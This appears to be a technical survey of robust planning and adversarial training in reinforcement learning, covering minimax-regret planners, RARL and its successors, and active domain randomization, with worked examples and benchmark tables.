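For a single known MDP, this equation is exact. To plan for a set of MDPs, Rigter and colleagues treat the loss as a cost and apply robust value iteration to it:

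$$\rho(s) = \min_a\ \max_{\theta}\left[g_\theta(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}P_\theta(s'\mid s,a)\,\rho(s')\right]$$

They originally claimed that this finds the exact minimax-regret policy when the uncertainties are independent, meaning the uncertainty set is $(s,a)$-rectangular. In that case, as in an ordinary robust MDP, an adversary that chooses $\theta$ afresh at each step would seem to have no more power than one that chooses it once.

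### Why independence is not enough

*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Rigter, 2022) corrects this claim, stating that the method is only approximate for independent uncertainties. The loss at one step depends on the optimal value of the next state, and therefore on parameters that matter only later. When the adversary changes $\theta$ at the next step, the two optimal values no longer cancel.

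A task with two decisions shows the effect. The agent can accept a first offer worth $v$, which ends the task, or go on to a second stage, where it can accept a second offer worth $u$ or take a guaranteed 4. Each offer is independently worth 0 or 10, and the agent chooses without knowing either value. There is no discounting.

| Plan | True largest regret | Regret computed step by step |
|---|---|---|
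| Accept the first offer | 10 | 10 |
| Go on and accept the second offer | 10 | 10 |
| Go on and take the sure 4 | 6 | 12 |

The last plan always earns 4, and no plan can earn more than 10, so its regret is at most 6. The recursion counts a loss of 6 for going on, which is the loss if the first offer is worth 10 and the second 0. It then counts another 6 for taking the sure 4, which is the loss if the second offer is worth 10. The second offer cannot be worth both 0 and 10, but the recursion adds the two losses and so rejects the best of the three plans.

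A better recursion is unlikely to solve this problem efficiently. Rigter cites a theorem from *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh, 2016) as proof that even finding the largest regret of a given policy is NP-hard for independent uncertainties. For maximin, by contrast, rectangularity makes the whole planning problem tractable.

### Planning several steps at once

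The method was designed mainly for coupled uncertainties, where a stepwise adversary is too strong. When planning for an underwater glider, for example, the direction of the current may be unknown, but the currents in neighbouring places are related. An adversary that can reverse the current at every step would make the planner prepare for patterns of current that do not occur.

Rigter and colleagues weaken the adversary with options, which are short plans that the agent follows for $n$ steps. The adversary chooses one candidate MDP at the start of each option and must keep it until the option ends. In the task with two offers, a two-step option covers both decisions, so the adversary must settle on one value for each offer. The planner then calculates the correct regret of 6 for the last plan and selects that plan from the three.

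With coupled uncertainties, the computed regret is always an upper bound on the true largest regret. Multiplying $n$ by a whole number never raises the best bound the planner can reach, and as $n$ grows the problem approaches the original one. The correction does not affect these results. Rigter and colleagues also limit how far the one-step calculation can overestimate a policy's largest regret:

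$$\left(\delta_C + 2\delta_{V^*} + 2\delta_T C_{\max}H\right)H$$

Here $\delta_C$, $\delta_{V^*}$ and $\delta_T$ are the largest differences between candidate MDPs in expected action costs, optimal values and transition probabilities (measured by total variation). $C_{\max}$ is the largest expected cost of an action, and $H$ bounds the expected number of steps to the goal. This limit is informative only if the candidates are very similar. Suppose $H$ is 20, costs are at most 1 and identical across candidates, optimal values differ by up to 1, and transition probabilities differ by up to 0.05. The limit is then 80, although the true regret cannot exceed 20.

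Longer options take a lot of computation because each one requires its own mixed-integer program. If every state can lead to three others, a three-step option has up to 27 end states and a six-step option up to 729. The time to solve a program can grow exponentially with its size.

Rigter and colleagues tested the method on three problems with coupled uncertainties. In a medical task, a planner chooses among three treatments over a week for a patient whose response is unknown. In a rescue task, an agent crosses a grid without knowing exactly where the swamps and obstacles are. Each of these tasks used 15 candidate MDPs. In the third task, a glider crosses part of the Norwegian Sea at an unknown time between 6am and 6pm, and 12 hourly forecasts of real currents serve as the candidates.

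The method of Rigter and colleagues generally had a lower maximum regret than maximin planning, myopic regret and planning for the average MDP. The program of Ahmed and colleagues also did well on the rescue and glider tasks, but did not finish the medical task within 600 seconds. With longer options, Rigter's method improved enough to outperform Ahmed's. Rigter and colleagues attribute this improvement to memory, since an option can choose different actions in the same state at different steps. On 100 further MDPs for each problem, the method's advantage largely remained in the rescue and medical tasks but was less clear in the glider task.

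The experiments scored every method by its largest regret, which the new method is designed to minimise. They show that the new method approximates minimax regret well, but not that its policies would be preferable to someone who cares about worst-case value.

### Exact search and more than one policy

*Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (Lutz, Vos and colleagues, 2026) returns to exact planning for a finite set of candidate MDPs, but lets the designer prepare $k$ policies in advance and choose one after learning which MDP is the true one. For instance, a rescue team might have time to rehearse only two plans, then survey the area before choosing between them. With $k=1$, this is ordinary minimax regret for deterministic memoryless policies.

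Lutz and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard even for $k=1$, using 3-SAT. This is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a list of variables satisfies every clause of a formula, where a clause such as "$a$ or $b$ or not $c$" has three parts, at least one of which must hold. Their construction has one MDP per clause and one state per variable, and the agent's action in a state sets that variable to true or false. If the choice satisfies the clause, the agent succeeds and earns a reward. Otherwise it moves to the next variable, and it fails if it runs out of variables. (With discounting, later rewards have to be larger so that every success is worth the same at the start.)

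Any single clause is easy to satisfy, so each MDP has a policy that succeeds in it. But a single policy must use the same assignment in every MDP, so it has zero regret only if that assignment satisfies every clause. An algorithm that computes minimax regret would therefore also solve 3-SAT. Randomising wouldn't make this easier, because a random policy has zero regret only if every assignment it might produce satisfies the formula.

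The KAPS algorithm uses branch and bound, which divides the possible solutions into groups and discards any group that cannot contain a better solution than the best one found so far.

1. It plans for the average of the candidate MDPs and records the resulting policy's largest regret as the best so far.
2. It picks a state that this policy visits often and splits the remaining policies into those that take the suggested action there and those that do not.
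3. For each group, it finds the best achievable value in each MDP separately under the group's restrictions. The largest shortfall from the unrestricted optimum is a lower bound on the regret of every policy in the group.
4. It discards the group if this bound is no better than the best regret so far. Otherwise it tries a new policy from the group and splits it again.

In the machine example, forbidding the risky action gives a regret bound of 10, so the search can discard the safe policy once it has found the risky policy, whose regret is 2.86. For larger $k$, an outer search also determines which MDPs share a policy.

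With one policy and a five-minute limit, KAPS found the lowest regret on 11 of 13 test problems and was within 0.01 of it on the other two. It proved its answer optimal on nine problems, while the program of Ahmed and colleagues did so on three. The table gives the largest regret on four of the problems, each in its own units.

| Problem | States | Candidate MDPs | Rigter and colleagues, three-step options | Ahmed and colleagues, exact program | KAPS |
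|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster rescue | 32 | 12 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Disaster rescue, large | 100 | 20 | 1.18 | 9.28 | 1.06 |
| Taxi | 501 | 6 | 38.9 | 21.3 | 12.5 |
| Maintenance, large | 501 | 18 | 59.9 | 59.9 | 59.9 |

KAPS solved the large maintenance problem in nine seconds. After 300 seconds, the exact program had found the same policy but was far from proving it optimal. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the three-step method, because Lutz and colleagues ran it without the time-dependent policies that helped it in the earlier experiments. A much simpler heuristic also did surprisingly well. It computes the best policy for each candidate MDP and keeps the one with the smallest maximum regret, which gave 0.49 on the smaller rescue problem in under a second.

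Across the benchmarks, the largest drop in regret came from preparing two policies instead of one. A second policy removed all regret in the power-management problem and in Frozen Lake, a small grid task with holes in unknown places, and reduced it substantially elsewhere. In the machine example, either always playing safe or always taking the risk is optimal, depending on $p$, so an owner who prepares both policies and learns $p$ before starting has no regret. Much of a single policy's regret may therefore come from committing to it before knowing the environment. An agent could partly avoid this by learning about the environment as it acts, but Lutz and colleagues exclude such agents because one policy with memory could contain many different plans.

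### The need for a known model

All these planners need a list of states and actions, and most need a finite set of candidate MDPs with known rewards and transition probabilities. They also need each candidate's optimal value, because regret is measured against it. With a few hundred states, ordinary value iteration computes this value quickly. For a robot with continuous joint angles, or a maze where the agent sees only a small window, finding the optimal value can be as hard as the original task.

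One way round this is to measure regret against an existing baseline policy, as Petrik and colleagues do. The planner can then improve on the baseline where the model is accurate and fall back on it elsewhere. However, this regret doesn't measure how far the policy is from the best achievable, and their version of the problem is also NP-hard.

Rigter suggests still using the optimal value, but learning it. If the friction coefficient is unknown, for example, a designer could train a neural network to estimate the optimal value of each action at many friction settings, then train a policy to minimise the losses calculated from those estimates. Training the network would take a lot of computation for large problems, though giving it the friction value as an input would let it apply what it learns at one setting to others. PAIRED needs neither a model nor a precomputed optimum, because it trains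 a second agent to estimate what is achievable in each level.

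## Training against disturbing forces in robust adversarial reinforcement learning

Robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL) applies the maximin rule to robots with too many states to list. One neural network, the protagonist, learns to control a simulated robot while a second network learns to push the robot in whatever way lowers the protagonist's return. The second network replaces the uncertainty set of transition probabilities that a designer would otherwise have to write down. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues proposed the method in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017), and later researchers have tested it and tried to repair it. The method's central assumption is that an error in a simulator has much the same effect on a robot as an extra force.

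### Modelling errors as extra forces

Suppose a simulator gives a cart a mass of 1 when the real cart's mass is 1.25. A push of 10 accelerates the simulated cart by 10 and the real one by only 8. Adding a force of −2 in the simulator removes the difference. Unexpected friction can also be represented as an added force, this time against the direction of motion. Pinto and colleagues thought it infeasible to list every way a simulator might be wrong. They hypothesised that a policy that could withstand all disturbing forces would also cope with changes in mass, friction and other conditions.

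The correspondence is only approximate. In the example, the missing force is −2 for a push of 10, −1 for a push of 5 and 0 when the cart is coasting. An adversary that can apply any force up to 2 covers all three cases, but it can also push a coasting cart, which an error in the mass would not do, so the protagonist trains for more than the designer intended. A walking robot can have the opposite problem, because an adversary that pushes only on the feet cannot reproduce every effect of a heavier torso.

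The idea of treating errors as disturbances comes from H-infinity control, a branch of engineering that designs controllers for the worst disturbance of a given size. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Taming the Adversary*, give its usual measure of how sensitive a controlled system is:

$$\|T_\pi\|_\infty^2=\sup_{w\neq 0}\ \frac{\sum_t\|y_t\|^2}{\sum_t\|w_t\|^2}$$

$w_t$ is the disturbance at step $t$, and $y_t$ contains the quantities that should stay small, such as a robot's tilt. The supremum corresponds to the sequence of disturbances that does the most damage relative to its size. *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control* (2022) describes the same problem in terms of an adversary with a fixed limit on its average power.

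A one-dimensional example shows how a controller can do better on this measure but worse without disturbances. Let $x_t$ be a vehicle's distance from the middle of its lane, with $x_{t+1}=x_t+u_t+w_t$. The controller steers back by $u_t=-kx_t$, and both $x_t$ and $u_t$ should stay small. Without disturbances, the best $k$ is about 0.62, and the squared distances and corrections add up to 1.62 times the square of the initial distance. With $k=1$, they add up to 2 times that square. But the worst disturbance for these controllers is a long steady push, for which the ratio above approaches $1+1/k^2$. This is 3.62 for the first controller and 2 for the second, so the second is less sensitive to disturbances.

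Jun Morimoto and Kenji Doya brought this approach into reinforcement learning in 2005. Their method learned a controller and a disturbance together, without a model of the system. Pinto and colleagues extended it to deep neural networks.

### The game and its training loop

At each time step, both players observe the state $s_t$. The protagonist chooses an action $a_t$ and the adversary a force $w_t$. The two play a zero-sum game:

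$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\nu}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t,w_t)\right],\qquad a_t\sim\pi(s_t),\quad w_t\sim\nu(s_t),\quad \|w_t\|\le F$$

The protagonist's policy is $\pi$, the adversary's is $\nu$, and $F$ caps the force. In robust MDP terms, $\nu$ is a stepwise adversary with an $s$-rectangular uncertainty set, because it can choose a new force in every state but must do so without observing the protagonist's action.

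Computing an equilibrium of this game exactly is impractical for a robot with continuous actions. RARL therefore alternates between the players:

1. It freezes the adversary, runs a batch of episodes with both players acting, and uses the rewards to update the protagonist. It repeats this a set number of times.
2. It freezes the protagonist and updates the adversary in the same way, with the sign of the rewards reversed.
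3. It returns to the first step, and continues until training ends.

The adversary has to keep learning because the protagonist could overfit to any fixed pattern of pushes. Pinto and colleagues choose where the adversary can push so that it attacks the robot's weak points. The adversary's abilities need not match the protagonist's, and they suggest that in a simulator it could even change friction or mass partway through an episode.

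The adversary can learn subtle pushes. In the task of balancing a pole on a cart, it pushes a fast-moving cart in the direction of travel, so that the pole falls unless the cart speeds up even more. The obvious attack, pushing against the cart's motion, would help the protagonist slow down and steady the pole.

The cap $F$ largely determines what the protagonist learns. With $F=0$, RARL is ordinary reinforcement learning. With a very large $F$, the adversary can always stop the robot from succeeding, so the protagonist has no successes to learn from. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Adversarial Perturbations in Action Space* (Liu, Kuang and Wang, 2024) tested a similar adversary that replaces a fraction of each motor command with its own. A fraction of 0.2 clearly lowered returns in the training environment on some tasks, including a hopping robot, while 0.01 left them nearly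 unchanged. But on most tasks, the policies trained with 0.2 kept more of their original performance when the robots' masses were changed. Returns in the training environment did not fall steadily as the fraction rose, so a good value is hard to find without training many times.

### The 2017 experiments

Pinto and colleagues tested RARL on five tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator. The baseline was trust region policy optimization (TRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy. RARL also used TRPO to train both of its players. The researchers trained 50 policies per task with each method, using different random seeds, because only a small fraction of ordinary training runs produces a stable gait on tasks such as Walker2d.

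The table gives the return of the best policy from each method when nothing disturbs the robot.

| Task | Where the adversary pushes in training | TRPO | RARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| InvertedPendulum | Centre of the pole | 1000 ± 0 | 1000 ± 0 |
| HalfCheetah | Torso and both feet | 5093 ± 44 | 5444 ± 97 |
| Swimmer | Centre of the body | 358 ± 2.4 | 354 ± 1.5 |
| Hopper | Foot | 3614 ± 2.2 | 3590 ± 7.4 |
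| Walker2d | Both feet | 5418 ± 87 | 5854 ± 159 |

Both methods solve the pendulum task perfectly. Of the other four tasks, RARL's best policy scores 7% higher on HalfCheetah, 8% higher on Walker2d, and about 1% lower on the remaining two. RARL's average over all 50 seeds is higher on all four, so the adversary seems to have helped more by preventing poor runs than by improving the best ones.

Pinto and colleagues ran two further tests of robustness. In one, they froze each protagonist and trained a new adversary against it. The RARL policies held up better than the baseline, but they had already trained against similar adversaries. The other test was more informative because it changed the robots' masses and the friction, which had stayed fixed during training. RARL's returns fell less than the baseline's as these values moved away from the originals. When both changed together for Hopper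 and HalfCheetah, RARL had the higher return for most combinations.

These results support the claim that training against forces can prepare a robot for other kinds of change. However, Pinto and colleagues compared their method only with one that makes no attempt at robustness. They did not test randomising mass and friction during training, a simpler option for someone who already suspects that these will vary.

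### Why one adversary can mislead

Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, made that comparison and questioned whether one adversary is enough. They describe a robot walking east while an adversary blows wind at it from the north or the south. If the adversary always blows from the north in a given state, the robot learns to lean north there and may fall over when the wind stops.

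Some invented payoffs show why further training need not fix this.

| Robot's gait | Wind from the north | Wind from the south |
|---|---|---|
| Lean north | 10 | 0 |
| Lean south | 0 | 10 |
| Walk carefully | 6 | 6 |

Walking carefully is the maximin choice, but if the robot knows which wind will blow, leaning into it is better. If the robot leans north, the adversary's best reply is a south wind, and the robot then learns to lean south. The two can keep switching like this without the robot ever learning to walk carefully. The robot would learn to walk carefully if each wind blew in half the episodes, because leaning either way would then average only 5.

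The equilibrium of this game therefore needs an adversary that chooses a direction at random and keeps pushing that way. A standard policy network cannot easily do this, because it usually outputs one preferred force and adds Gaussian noise at each step. If the noise is small, the force is predictable, and if it is large, the pushes roughly cancel out over time instead of acting like a strong, steady wind.

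Robustness via adversary populations (RAP), the method of Vinitsky and colleagues, trains several adversaries at once. It draws one at random for each episode and updates each adversary using only the episodes it took part in. If the protagonist becomes too specialised against one adversary, another can exploit this by attacking differently. RAP does not explicitly reward variety among the adversaries and relies on their different random starting weights to produce it.

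To check for overfitting, Vinitsky and colleagues paired protagonists with adversaries from other training runs. Protagonists trained against a single adversary did well against it but very badly against adversaries from any other run, a weakness that the returns during training would not have revealed. Protagonists trained against three adversaries did about equally well against their own adversaries and those from other runs. The adversaries in the larger groups might have been weaker, however, so tests without any adversary provide stronger evidence.

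For those tests, Vinitsky and colleagues trained three robots with ten seeds per method. They tuned the settings on validation tasks that changed the torso's mass and scaled all friction together. The eight held-out tasks for each robot gave some body parts high friction and the rest low friction. Domain randomization had a considerable advantage because it trained directly on the validation ranges of mass and friction. The table shows the average return over the eight held-out tasks and then the return on the worst one.

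| Training | Hopper | Half-Cheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 472 / 410 | 5592 / 4400 | 2908 / 130 |
| One adversary | 913 / 490 | 5664 / 5110 | 3206 / 420 |
| Three adversaries | 1598 / 600 | 6046 / 4960 | 3272 / 210 |
| Five adversaries | 1565 / 580 | 6406 / 5560 | 3203 / 160 |
| Domain randomization | 1636 / 1560 | 3656 / 2800 | 3613 / 700 |

Three adversaries gave a higher average return than one for every robot, although by only 2% for Ant. One adversary still beat none on these tasks, but on the validation tasks it changed the average return by −7% for Hopper, −1% for Half-Cheetah and almost nothing for Ant, so its benefit was inconsistent. This revises the 2017 result but doesn't directly contradict it, because Vinitsky and colleagues used a different kind of adversary, which adds its own commands to the robot's motors at up to a quarter of the protagonist's maximum.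 They suspect that RARL did better in the original experiments because Pinto and colleagues had chosen suitable points on the legs to push.

For two of the three robots, domain randomization, which optimises the average, gave a better worst case than the methods that train for the worst case. For Hopper, training with a population of three adversaries gave almost the same average as domain randomization, but the population's policies scored over 2,000 on five tasks and only about 600 on the other three. Domain randomization scored between 1,560 and 1,710 on all eight. It also had the best worst case for Ant, where the populations did worse than a single adversary, although the spread between seeds is large. A likely reason is that an adversary acting through the motors cannot imitate uneven friction, as Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge.

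Domain randomization can fail, as it did on Half-Cheetah when the friction multiplier ranged from 0.1 to 0.9. The policy learned to do well on slippery floors by sacrificing performance on the others, and it did worse than a policy from ordinary training even under the conditions it had trained on. When Vinitsky and colleagues changed the range to between 0.5 and 1.5, domain randomization became the most robust method. With RAP, they did not have to choose a friction range, but they did have to choose the number of adversaries and a limit on their strength. For Hopper, results on the held-out tasks improved up to three adversaries and then roughly declined, perhaps because a fixed amount of training left less experience for each one.

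Vinitsky and colleagues had no theoretical explanation for why populations of adversaries help. Their protagonists also had no memory, so they could not identify the adversary they faced and adapt to it.

### How alternating updates become unstable

The training loop can fail because of how it updates the players, which is unrelated to the choice of uncertainty set. Control theorists often study a new method first on linear-quadratic systems, in which the next state is a linear function of the current state and the inputs, and the costs are quadratic. Zhang, Hu and Başar did this for RARL in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2020). They report that greedily alternating the players' updates can easily destabilise even these simple systems, and they propose other ways to update the players.

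This can happen in the lane-keeping example if a penalty of $3w_t^2$, a common device in control theory, replaces the cap on the adversary's force. If the protagonist first trains without disturbances, it learns $k\approx0.62$. The adversary can then choose $w_t=0.62x_t$, which exactly cancels the steering. The vehicle never returns to the middle, and at each step the protagonist's cost exceeds the adversary's penalty by about $0.24x_t^2$, so the adversary's total gain grows without limit. Against $k=1$, the penalty for any disturbance would exceed what the adversary gained from it. So a good robust controller exists, but when the protagonist learns the best response to a weak adversary, it moves to a policy that the next adversary can exploit without limit.

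Other results for such systems are more encouraging. *Provably Efficient Actor-Critic for Risk-Sensitive and Robust Adversarial RL* (2021) studies when learning reaches the global optimum in a linear-quadratic case. It uses the equivalence between RARL and a form of risk-sensitive learning in which an exponential utility gives extra weight to bad outcomes. These results do not automatically carry over to neural networks controlling a robot with many joints.

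Donti, Roderick and colleagues (2020) used RARL as a baseline on five simulated control problems in *Enforcing Robust Control Guarantees within Neural Network Policies*. They knew the maximum size of the disturbances in advance, and generated a damaging disturbance within that limit for each trained controller. RARL became unstable on both problems with randomly generated dynamics, and often became unstable during training too. A classical robust linear controller remained stable on all five problems.

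RARL stayed stable on the other three problems, which were a pole on a cart, a quadcopter and a small electricity grid. On the cart, its loss under attack (lower is better) was 41.2, compared with 42.2 for the robust linear controller and 172.1 for ordinary reinforcement learning. On the quadcopter, the losses were 63.1, 64.8 and 137.6 respectively. The results of Donti and colleagues confirm that RARL can add robustness but is not guaranteed to.

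A year earlier, Ma, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, had met similar trouble with a simulated car. The protagonist kept to a lane or changed lanes on an empty road, while the adversary altered its acceleration and steering by up to 20% of their maximum. Ma and colleagues saw three kinds of failure in zero-sum training:

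- The protagonist became too cautious to drive well.
- It failed early in training and never recovered, because the adversary was already too strong for it.
- The adversary applied the maximum disturbance all the time, which made it predictable, and the protagonist overfitted to it.

Ma and colleagues tried two changes. The first gave the adversary a bonus for staying below the maximum disturbance, so the game was no longer zero-sum. The second was neural fictitious self-play, in which each player trains against the average of its opponent's past behaviour. Like training against a population, this prevents the protagonist from adapting only to the latest opponent. Only the combination worked well, with no collisions under heavy random disturbances or against a newly trained adversary. When Ma and colleagues limited how fast the steering could turn, to imitate a real test car, or varied the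 distance between the axles, the combination was safer than ordinary training, but its driving performance was slightly lower. Most of the other adversarial methods, including RARL, were worse than ordinary training in both safety and performance.

### Holding the adversary back

Most later work keeps the learned adversary but limits how hard it attacks. Zhai, Luo and colleagues (2022) explain in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint* that when a system is hard to stabilise, learning to be a powerful adversary is easier than learning to control the system. They constrain the adversary so that the system stays stable during training. Liu and colleagues instead adjust the adversary's share of each motor command during training, according to how far its action is from the protagonist's.

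Lee and Lee return to the H-infinity ratio, training the adversary to maximise the protagonist's total cost divided by the total squared force. Doubling every force quadruples the denominator, so this raises the ratio only if the cost more than quadruples. On a double pendulum, their method had the lowest cost of the methods compared at every force level, including one beyond the training range, and in eight of nine combinations of masses. The advantage was smaller on a single pendulum. A robot that starts out of balance has some cost even without a disturbance, so an adversary could make the ratio arbitrarily large by shrinking its force towards zero. Lee and Lee add a constant to the denominators in the training updates, which should weaken this incentive.

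#### An adversary that must leave the task solvable

Huang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training*, change both the adversary's goal and the protagonist's updates. The adversary maximises

$$-\alpha V(\pi,\nu)+(1-\alpha)\max_{\pi'}V(\pi',\nu)$$

where $V(\pi,\nu)$ is the protagonist's value against adversary $\nu$. With $\alpha=1$ this is the maximin adversary of RARL. With $\alpha=0.5$ it is half the protagonist's regret, so the method has the same aim as PAIRED. An additional "oracle" agent, trained against the current adversary, estimates the best achievable value.

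The difference showed in a task where a car had to merge onto a highway while the adversary controlled another car. Within about 20 iterations, the maximin adversary learned to block the main lane before the protagonist could enter it. The protagonist then hit the end of the ramp whatever it did, and its return stayed at the minimum for the rest of training. Under regret, the adversary gains nothing from an impossible task, because the best achievable value is as low as the protagonist's. With $\alpha=0.5$, the adversary left a way through, and the protagonist learned to merge and then move straight to the far lane. This protagonist also did much better than the alternatives when Huang and colleagues varied the other car's aggressiveness.

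A similar pattern appeared in a lunar-landing task where the adversary delays the protagonist's commands. Setting $\alpha$ to 0.4 or 0.5 gave the most robust policies. Values of 0.6 and 1 made the protagonist too cautious, and a value of 0 left it fragile.

"Stackelberg" in the title refers to a game in which one player commits first and the other responds. Huang and colleagues argue that this fits robust training better, since a designer chooses the policy before it is tested in the world. The order matters because, with neural networks, the best value the protagonist can guarantee by moving first may differ from the value it gets by moving second. They therefore update the protagonist's policy in a way that accounts for how the adversary would respond to each change. With $\alpha$ fixed at 0.5, this made training steadier than ordinary alternating updates. The method requires second derivatives,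 whose number grows with the square of the number of network weights, so large networks would need approximations.

#### An adversary that starts out random

Reddi, Tölle and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula*, leave the final goal as maximin but make the adversary less rational at first. Their method, QARL, gives the adversary a temperature $\tau$ and has it choose forces with probabilities

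$$\nu(w\mid s)\ \propto\ \exp\left(-Q(s,w)/\tau\right)$$

where $Q(s,w)$ is the return that the protagonist can expect after force $w$. Suppose one push would leave the protagonist with 8 and another with 10. At a temperature of 10, the adversary picks the more damaging push 55% of the time. At 1 it does so 88% of the time, and near 0 almost always. QARL lowers the temperature during training, but only as far as it can without the protagonist's estimated return falling below a set threshold.

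Reddi and colleagues tested this on 15 MuJoCo tasks with ten seeds and deliberately strong forces. They compared each method with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm, trained without an adversary. The performance column gives the final return against an adversary newly trained to attack the frozen policy. The robustness column gives the return without an adversary when properties such as mass and friction change.

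| Method | Performance relative to SAC | Robustness relative to SAC |
|---|---|---|
| RARL | −5.7% | +10.1% |
| RARL with a gradually rising force cap | −14.7% | −3.3% |
| QARL | +4.2% | +48.7% |

RARL's gain in robustness confirms the main 2017 finding on a larger set of tasks, but the gain is modest and comes with lower performance. Gradually raising the cap on the adversary's force did not help, which suggests that early training works better against a strong but unskilled adversary than against a skilled but weak one. In a maze where the adversary blew wind at a four-legged robot, QARL's protagonist learned to anchor itself with one leg and move with the others. It could reach the goal in wind four times as strong as in training, while RARL's protagonist never learned to solve the maze.

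#### An adversary that eases off near a fall

In September 2026, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, added two changes to QARL and called the result RACER. One penalises the adversary when the robot is already close to failing. Its reward becomes

$$r_{\text{adv}}=-\left(r+R(s)\right)$$

where $r$ is the protagonist's reward, and the risk $R(s)$ rises when, for example, the robot's torso drops below a certain height. If a push would cut the protagonist's reward by 1 but raise the risk by 2, the adversary is better off not making it. The aim is for the protagonist to spend less time falling over, when it learns little, and more time practising under pressure. This also means that the adversary no longer looks for the true worst case.

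The other change penalises large disagreements between the two networks that SAC uses to estimate values. SAC takes the lower of the two estimates to avoid overestimating them, but Wu and colleagues found that adversarial training can drive the estimates far apart, which makes the lower one much too pessimistic.

They then trained a new adversary against each frozen policy. The table gives the mean return and standard deviation over five seeds. SAC faced no adversary, so its scores are only a reference.

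| Task | SAC | RARL | QARL | RACER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-Run | 261 ± 56 | 258 ± 50 | 254 ± 47 | 300 ± 47 |
| Hopper-Stand | 119 ± 160 | 153 ± 112 | 145 ± 196 | 190 ± 191 |
| Cheetah-Run | 275 ± 62 | 268 ± 52 | 293 ± 42 | 310 ± 27 |
| Cartpole-Balance | 498.5 ± 0.3 | 497.8 ± 1.2 | 498.3 ± 0.6 | 498.5 ± 0.3 |

RACER has the highest mean on every task, but most of its leads are small compared with the spread across five seeds. On Hopper-Stand, its lead of 45 over QARL is less than a quarter of either method's standard deviation. The table also weakens the case for QARL, which is slightly behind RARL on two of the four tasks and clearly ahead only on Cheetah-Run. RACER also did better than all the other methods in tests with no adversary but with changed masses, friction and damping.

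The best weight for the penalty on disagreement between the two value estimates is also uncertain. Compared with no penalty, weights of 0.0001 and 0.01 improved robustness on all four tasks, but 0.001 reduced it on all four. A real effect would be unlikely to reverse twice as the weight increases, so some of the differences are probably due to chance. Wu and colleagues also added their changes to RARL itself and improved its returns on Cheetah-Run, the only task they tried.

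Work on these repairs has also changed how researchers measure stability. *UACER* (2025), which uses a larger group of value networks to stabilize RARL, tests the protagonist under changed masses and friction after every five rounds of training and averages the percentage drops in performance between consecutive tests. This average can reveal repeated collapses during training even when the final policy is good, which matters if a designer can't be sure of stopping training at the right moment.

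## Learning which simulator settings to train on with active domain randomization

Domain randomization varies simulator settings that a designer expects to differ in the real world, such as friction or motor strength, instead of having an adversary push the robot. It usually draws these settings uniformly, so the agent may spend most of its training on conditions it has already mastered. *Active Domain Randomization* (Mehta, Diaz and colleagues, 2019) replaced the uniform draw with a group of samplers that learn during training which settings to propose.

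"Active Domain Randomization" first tests whether the choice of settings matters, using LunarLander, a simulated task of landing a spacecraft gently without wasting fuel. The main engine's strength is 13 by default and was varied from 8 to 20, with weaker engines making landing harder. An agent trained only on strengths from 8 to 11 did better across the full range than one trained uniformly on all of it, which spent only a quarter of its episodes between 8 and 11. However, designers can rarely pick such a range by hand because they don't know in advance which settings are hard, especially when many parameters vary at once.

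### Samplers, a discriminator and a reference simulator

The method needs a range for each parameter and a reference setting $\theta_{\text{ref}}$, normally the simulator's defaults. It trains the agent, the samplers (10 for LunarLander and 15 for the other tasks) and a discriminator, all at the same time. Each round has four steps:

1. Each sampler proposes a setting $\theta_i$. It moves through the ranges in small steps, changing a parameter by at most 5% of its range at a time, and restarts from a random point every 50 steps.
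2. The current policy runs in the simulator with setting $\theta_i$ and again in the reference simulator.
3. The discriminator, a small neural network, takes each transition (a state, an action and the next state) and estimates the probability that it came from a randomised simulator and not from the reference. Its average score over the trajectory $\tau_i$ determines the sampler's reward, $r_i = \log D(\tau_i)$.
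4. The agent updates its policy using the task's own rewards, from the randomised simulators only. The samplers learn from $r_i$, and the discriminator learns to separate the two kinds of trajectory.

If the discriminator gives a trajectory a probability of 0.9, the sampler's reward is −0.11. If the discriminator can only guess, the probability is 0.5 and the reward is −0.69. The reward is therefore highest in settings where the same policy behaves recognisably differently than in the reference. For example, a policy that lands smoothly at strength 13 but crashes at 9 produces two very different trajectories. Once the policy has learned to land at 9, the trajectories look more alike, the reward falls and the samplers move to other settings.

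A single sampler could settle on one setting and keep proposing it. To prevent this, Mehta and colleagues update the samplers jointly with Stein variational policy gradient:

$$\phi_i \leftarrow \phi_i + \frac{\epsilon}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left[k(\phi_j,\phi_i)\,\nabla_{\phi_j}J(\phi_j) + \alpha\,\nabla_{\phi_j}k(\phi_j,\phi_i)\right]$$

Here $\phi_i$ contains the parameters of sampler $i$, $J$ is a sampler's expected reward, $\epsilon$ is the step size and $k$ measures how similar two samplers are. The first term moves each sampler towards higher reward, giving more weight to the reward gradients of similar samplers. The second pushes similar samplers apart, with a strength set by $\alpha$.

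### What the samplers look for

The samplers' reward contains neither the agent's return nor the best achievable return, so the method follows neither maximin nor minimax regret. The agent maximises its average return over a distribution of settings that keeps changing. The method does not drive the samplers to the worst setting or guarantee any lower bound on the policy's value, even inside the training ranges.

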